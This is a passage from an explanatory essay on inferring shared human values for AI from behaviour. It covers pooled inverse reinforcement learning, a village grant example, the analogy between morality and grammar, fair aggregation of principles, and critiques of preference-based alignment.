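Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if a designer pools everyone's recorded behaviour and runs an ordinary feature-matching algorithm on it, such as Abbeel and Ng's or maximum entropy IRL, the resulting policy does about as well, judged by the shared weights, as picking one person at random and letting them make all the decisions. This can take a lot of data. With ten features and γ at 0.9, total reward can't exceed about 32. To be 95% sure of coming within 1 point of the randomly chosen person, a designer would need about 266,000 people and 44 steps from each, by their formula. They expect large datasets to be available, and mention one on ethical dilemmas that came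 from 1.3 million people.

A randomly chosen person does fairly well on average if the noise is small. The shortfall from the best policy can grow with the noise and the number of features, and adding more people doesn't remove it, because many of them act on distorted weights. Contrary to their expectations, Noothigattu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even with unlimited data, because two different sets of shared weights can produce exactly the same pattern of behaviour even though the best actions under them differ.

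In easier cases, an algorithm can do much better than the average person. Suppose a village is choosing how to spend a grant. Each plan affects children and pensioners, and the shared weight for each group is 1.

| Plan | Benefit to children | Benefit to pensioners | Value by the shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| C | −0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

A villager whose own weights are 1.5 for children and 0.8 for pensioners values A at 2.3 and B at 2.8, so she chooses B. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about 13% of villagers choose A, and the rest divide evenly between B and C. A vote would therefore reject the best plan. But a learner that knows the shape of the noise can infer from these proportions that the two groups have roughly equal weights, which make A the best plan.

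Noothigattu and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind on similar problems with 500 simulated people. It reliably found the best option well before that option became the most popular. The algorithm relies on strong assumptions, including that noise is Gaussian and that choices don't affect later ones.

### Is morality like grammar?

Noothigattu and colleagues defend the idea of a shared reward with an analogy that John Rawls took from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Speakers know the grammar of their language but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Rawls suggested that people similarly have moral rules in mind and follow them imperfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues add that research in moral psychology has supported the theory.

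The analogy with grammar works for some moral failures. Someone who snaps at a colleague after a bad night will often apologise, much as a speaker who says "the keys is on the table" will correct herself. The analogy works less well for lasting disagreements. A woman who opposes assisted dying doesn't usually decide she has made a slip when she learns most people support it. Speakers of different languages also follow different grammars without any of them being wrong.

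The village could have produced the same votes without any shared standard. Suppose a few villagers want to treat children and pensioners equally, and the rest are split evenly between those who sincerely believe children should come first and those who believe pensioners should. The learner would still recommend Plan A, based on a morality that hardly anybody in the village accepts. Observing the villagers for longer would give more exact estimates of their individual weights. If they clearly divided into two camps, the designer might realize that the model was wrong, but still wouldn't know which camp, if either, was mistaken. Plan A may be a good compromise, but the case for it would then depend on the value of compromise, not on an underlying standard that everybody shares.

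Shared errors are a further problem. A grammatical construction is correct in a community's language if nearly everyone there uses it, but slavery is wrong even if nearly everyone approves of it. Averaging can reduce mistakes that vary from person to person, but it preserves the ones people share. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from people whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system could lead to bad behaviour, and they advise choosing the teachers carefully.

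A designer who excludes some people's behaviour has to decide whose to exclude. Excluding violent criminals from a study of how to treat strangers seems easy to justify, while excluding people whose religion makes them unpopular does not, but the designer can't tell from the data which exclusions are justified. Including everybody is also a choice, since it gives more influence to people who produce more data and none to those who produce no data, such as future generations.

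Gabriel starts from Rawls's view that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live, which fits poorly with the grammar analogy. Gabriel infers that even a designer who had found the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone, and would be imposing it on those who disagreed. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles. One is to find principles that people accept for different reasons, as many do with basic human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society.

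A third approach is to combine everyone's views by voting or averaging, but economists have proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates at least one very mild requirement. Agreement on principles can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Still, people can discuss that disagreement openly, which they can't do if an algorithm has already averaged their views.

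### Inferring values from other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, which supplied the example of Miriam and her vaccine, proposes inferring people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. People care about many things they never get a chance to act on. For instance, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, without having seen him near one, because we assume he values his health and know that scorpions threaten it.

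The paper calculates the value of an outcome *o* by adding its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) to the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact is the expected value of *xᵢ* if *o* happens minus its expected value if *o* doesn't, based on the person's own beliefs about the probabilities. Suppose a sting would be worth −50 to the cousin, and he thinks a scorpion in the room would raise his chance of a sting from 0 to 20%. The scorpion is then worth 0.2 × (−50) = −10 to him. An ordinary utility function could include the −10 but not show that it comes from the risk of a sting.

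The reason behind a value matters when the value comes from a false belief. Suppose the employer loses £10,000 when someone leaves within a year, and believes that 40% of women and 20% of men do so. He then expects to lose £4,000 on each woman and £2,000 on each man, which explains why he offers women less. If women are in fact no more likely to leave, a machine that had inferred his reasoning could tell him so, and he would have no reason to keep the gap. But if he instead dislikes paying women equally for its own sake, the £2,000 belongs in *r*(*o*), and correcting his beliefs would not change his offers.

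This method could therefore help a machine tell mistakes from prejudice, but both produce the same offers, so the machine would need other evidence about what he believes. The method doesn't show what the machine should do about either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats values as psychological facts, and leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if he smokes only because he underestimates the risk. It also predicts a prejudiced person's values in new situations as readily as anyone else's. For example, someone who wants a certain group to suffer will presumably welcome new ways of making them suffer.

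### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the problem to treating preferences as basic. They call four views *preferentist*: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a machine serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. IRL depends on the first view, and proposals to use IRL for alignment usually add at least one of the others.

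One of their criticisms is that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. It leaves out the concepts people use to reach the ranking, such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate an action. A designer could treat these concepts as features and learn their weights, but they are more complicated than most features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

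Another criticism is that people can't always weigh their values against each other. Suppose a woman must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she risks poverty, and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better, but that they aren't equally good. If they were equal, an extra £1,000 a year in the second country should settle the matter, but she might feel just as torn. An ordinary reward function has to give each option a number, so it can't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which suggest that people's preferences do have such gaps.

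They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each relevant value, tries to weigh the results against each other, and then decides. A machine using this model could recognise that the woman had got stuck at the second stage and leave the decision to her. An IRL system would instead infer an exchange rate between freedom and money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to learn concepts like honesty. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned about how people use such words, though they don't think language models would be good models of people on their own.

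They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. An assistant that makes job offers would then have to meet the standards of a fair recruiter, regardless of what its employer offered in the past. This answers the original objection more directly than the other replies, because the standard is about how recruiters ought to behave. But the quality of the standard depends on who negotiates it. If employers wrote the standards without asking applicants, they might well permit the £2,000 gap.

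A fair recruiter also has to know a lot about what particular people want. One applicant may care most about salary, and another about finishing in time to collect her children from school. Their past choices are useful evidence of these preferences, even if they don't show what the recruiter ought to do.
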